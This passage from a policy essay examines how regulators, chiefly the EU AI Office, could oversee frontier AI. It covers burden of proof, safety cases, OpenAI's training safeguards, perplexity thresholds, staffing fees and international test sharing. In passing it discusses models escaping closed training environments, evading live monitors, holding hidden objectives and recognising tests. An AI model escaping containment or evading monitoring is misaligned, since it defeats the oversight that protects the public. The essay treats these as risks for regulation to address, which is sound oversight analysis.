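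The AI Act may not allow purely random checks, because the Office can use such checks to assess compliance only after the documents have proved insufficient. The Office could instead say it was investigating a systemic risk, but a provider might argue that being picked at random is no reason to suspect one. A short amendment allowing random checks would resolve this.

### Making the developer prove safety

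Under most laws a regulator has to show that something is wrong before it can intervene, so missing evidence helps the company. Lawmakers can reverse this by requiring the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it or training it further.

Suppose a model may go on sale only if it attacks outsiders in fewer than 0.1% of runs, and its developer has 300 clean runs. By the 3/n rule, those runs support a ceiling of only 1% on the attack rate. If the regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous, the clean runs provide no evidence of danger, and the model goes on sale. If the developer has to prove that it is safe, the regulator can refuse the sale without running any tests until the developer has about 3,000 clean runs.

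The developer makes its argument in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

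A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A developer might claim that a training run won't harm outsiders because the closed environment stops 99% of escape attempts and live monitoring detects 90% of attempts. If these safeguards fail independently, 0.1% of attempts would escape undetected. But a model capable enough to escape the environment may also be capable enough to evade the monitor. If the two safeguards fail together, the share could be close to 1%, ten times the developer's figure, even though both percentages were correct.

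The regulator still needs people who would notice a hidden assumption, though it may need fewer of them. If a review takes 10 person-weeks, which is a guess, reviewing 15 models a year would take 150. The AI Office would have about 350 person-weeks if it spent a fifth of its time on evaluations. The remaining 200 or so would be enough for two full evaluations of the least convincing cases.

A regulator that can't judge safety cases will either approve whatever is well written or refuse everything. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former member of President Trump's White House staff, describes how the American government drifted towards refusing in 2026. It withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model, then had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a few companies. *What Should Be Done* argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer would have to show,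 so the answer to every request would be "no" until a standard existed. Companies learn little about safety from refusals that nobody can explain. The government was also short of people who could write a standard. CAISI's new head lost his job within days, and the rest of its staff had reportedly stopped work under official orders. The refusals didn't last, and OpenAI began a wide release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

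The EU also claims more in public than its law requires. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that companies have to prove their services are safe in order to operate in the EU, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. Under the AI Act, however, providers can sell their services before anyone has accepted that proof.

Shifting the burden of proof to developers doesn't solve the problem of missing tests. If no test can show that a model lacks hidden objectives, the developer can't show it either. The regulator would then have to either refuse every frontier model or accept weaker evidence, such as good containment. The law should specify which, because a small technical office shouldn't have to decide alone how much risk to accept.

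### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

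Several of OpenAI's proposed guidelines would help an outside inspector. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would keep records of agents' actions that nobody can later edit, attack their own closed environments to find gaps, and limit how often a model may recognise that it is in a test. The guidelines don't cover a model's use inside or outside the company. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). A run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time.

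In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the list was good and far ahead of current practice. But he doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worried about the approach of listing risks, presumably because a list can omit the risk that matters. He also wanted companies to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. That would give regulators far more data, since failed attempts should be much more common than successful ones.

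Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI already writes safety cases before training runs that it expects to improve a model meaningfully, and accepts that this slows it down (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). By November, OpenAI was reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements were slowing releases. The company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so its internal reviews can lead to a refusal. But the review bodies it names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the burden of proof has shifted within the company.

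Outsiders have some access, though less than Altman promised. In September he pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November places staff from four outside organisations in the company, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two seemed able to talk to employees and none could read internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. A legal right of access would make the assessors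 less dependent on how those relationships develop.

### A threshold that outsiders can't measure

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The company suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds.

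Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. A model with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain as someone guessing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. But perplexity also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose one company splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and its model has a perplexity of 16, while another splits it into 2,000 and gets 4. The two models predict the passage equally well, since 16 to the power of 1,000 equals 4 to the power of 2,000, even though the second has a much lower perplexity. Regulators could correct for this by measuring how well each model predicts a shared text per character, as long as no model had trained on that text.

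According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI also expects that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. A regulator without skilled staff would have to rely on the companies' judgement.

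The leading AI companies have commercial reasons to shape such rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of their safety concerns are sincere, but that cheaper competitors make OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerable (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). A requirement to prove safety costs a large company relatively little and could keep a small one out. That is a reason to apply the requirement only above a high threshold, and to have someone other than the leading companies write the standard.

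### Paying for people and computers

If the AI Office lacks staff, the obvious remedy is more funding, which the providers could supply. At a rough guess of €150,000 each, including overheads, the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommends would cost €24 million a year. Split equally among ten providers, that is €2.4 million each, or about 0.01% of turnover for a company with annual sales of €20 billion.

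Lawmakers could base an AI oversight fee on turnover or on the computing power used in training. They shouldn't cap it according to profit, as the Digital Services Act does, because some AI companies spend more than they earn. They should also set the fee in the law or by a fixed formula, so that providers can't bargain it down in return for cooperation.

A fee would fund the posts, but the Commission's pay scales and citizenship rule would still make them hard to fill. Exempting 40 testers from the pay scales and paying each an extra €200,000 would cost €8 million a year. The Office still couldn't match a seven-figure offer, but the UK institute recruited quickly without matching one. Political resistance may be a bigger obstacle than the money, since a tester in their twenties could earn more than the director who supervises them. Exempting testers from the citizenship rule would cost almost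 nothing and might help recruitment as much as higher pay.

Secondments are quicker. The Office could borrow testers for a year or two from universities, national agencies or another government's institute, without creating permanent posts. But the testers take their knowledge with them when they leave, and borrowing from a small pool leaves the lender short of staff. Companies have the most people to lend, but a tester who expects to return to a company, such as OpenAI, shouldn't evaluate it.

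Computing power is the easiest resource to guarantee. A law could require the provider to supply enough for each evaluation and let the regulator decide how to use it. The EU's rules on minimum speeds and logging already partly do this. The AI Office would need the guarantee mainly when testing for very rare failures. It would matter more to outside investigators such as METR and Redwood, who had to rely on OpenAI's credits.

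### Sharing tests between countries

Governments can also avoid doing the same work twice. Suppose five institutes each want to run a test that takes 88 person-weeks to build and 9 to run on a model. Working separately, they need 485 person-weeks in total. They need 133 if one institute builds the test and all five run it, and 97 if that institute also runs it for the others.

Sharing a test saves work, but a mistake in it, such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, would mislead all five institutes at once, and each government would have to trust results it didn't produce. A reasonable compromise would be to share the work of building the test and have two institutes run it separately, which would take 106 person-weeks. Confidentiality could still be an obstacle, because an institute that tests a model by voluntary agreement may need the company's consent to share its findings.

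At the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, governments reached "a shared ambition to invest in public sector capacity for testing" (UK government, 2023) and to share results where relevant. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together. The international network of government testers now works on shared methods.

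The latest call is more ambitious about testing. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, with assessment by qualified outside experts. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that they also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI passes agreed thresholds.

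The United States and China, which have the leading developers, did not sign. Neither did the UK, which has a large testing institute, nor France, Japan or India. Four of these six countries had joined the Seoul statement two years earlier. A verifying body without the six could write standards and compare methods, but it would need permission from outside its membership to examine most frontier models. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

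In their November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain also asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI (Uuk). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but doesn't inspect banks. If Canada intends a similar body, the new board could spread good methods but would leave testing to national institutes. Uuk also cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes the American midterm elections will make a global agreement easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects an agreement to take time.

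None of this adds much capacity yet. The 2023 summit at least announced an intention to invest in public testers. In Stanciuc's account of the 2026 call, the closest equivalent is a request that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, with no mention of who would pay. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI also argues for international standards, which it thinks could help with uneven technical capacity across countries. A shared standard would mean a small country didn't have to invent its own tests, but someone would still have to run them. The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers are more direct, and want Europe to expand its own expertise and evaluation infrastructure.

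Governments could make calls for binding commitments more credible by attaching a capacity statement to each one. The statement would say how many evaluations they plan to run each year, the staff and computing power these need, who pays, and what they will drop if the money doesn't arrive. Mandatory testing of 15 models a year for four dangers, at 100 person-weeks per danger for each model, would take 6,000 person-weeks a year, or about 136 full-time testers. A government that can't say where those testers would come from should commit to less.

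### Choosing a remedy

Most regulators have several shortfalls at once, so the order in which they address them matters. An office can narrow its scope within weeks, but hiring staff takes a year or more, and legislation often takes longer. Research may take longest of all, so governments should fund it from the start. It makes little sense to hire testers who will have no access, or to demand a right of access to model weights that an office can't store safely.

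| Shortfall | Typical sign | Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The law may exempt the activity, as with internal tests | Amend the law | Years of negotiation | Companies move the activity outside the new wording |
| Access | Companies refuse, delay or limit what testers see | A right of access, with fines for refusal | Secure facilities, risk of leaks | A foreign government forbids access |
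| Staff | Finished evaluations lag behind releases | Fees together with higher pay; until then, fewer dangers and random selection | Fees, political resistance to high salaries | Posts stay empty, or an unchecked model causes harm |
| Computing power | Testers have to cut the number of runs | A guaranteed supply under the regulator's control | Small for most tests | Nobody has time to use it |
| Standards or supervising bodies | Companies can't tell how to comply, or whom to ask | A later start for those duties, with a latest date | Products launched meanwhile may stay exempt | Lawmakers postpone again |
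| Use of existing methods | Outsiders find more in the same records | Training, set procedures and second reviews | Small | Managers don't enforce the procedures |
| A method that can test the claim | Full access still settles nothing | Research, and a burden of proof on the developer | Delayed or refused models | The regulator refuses everything or approves on trust |
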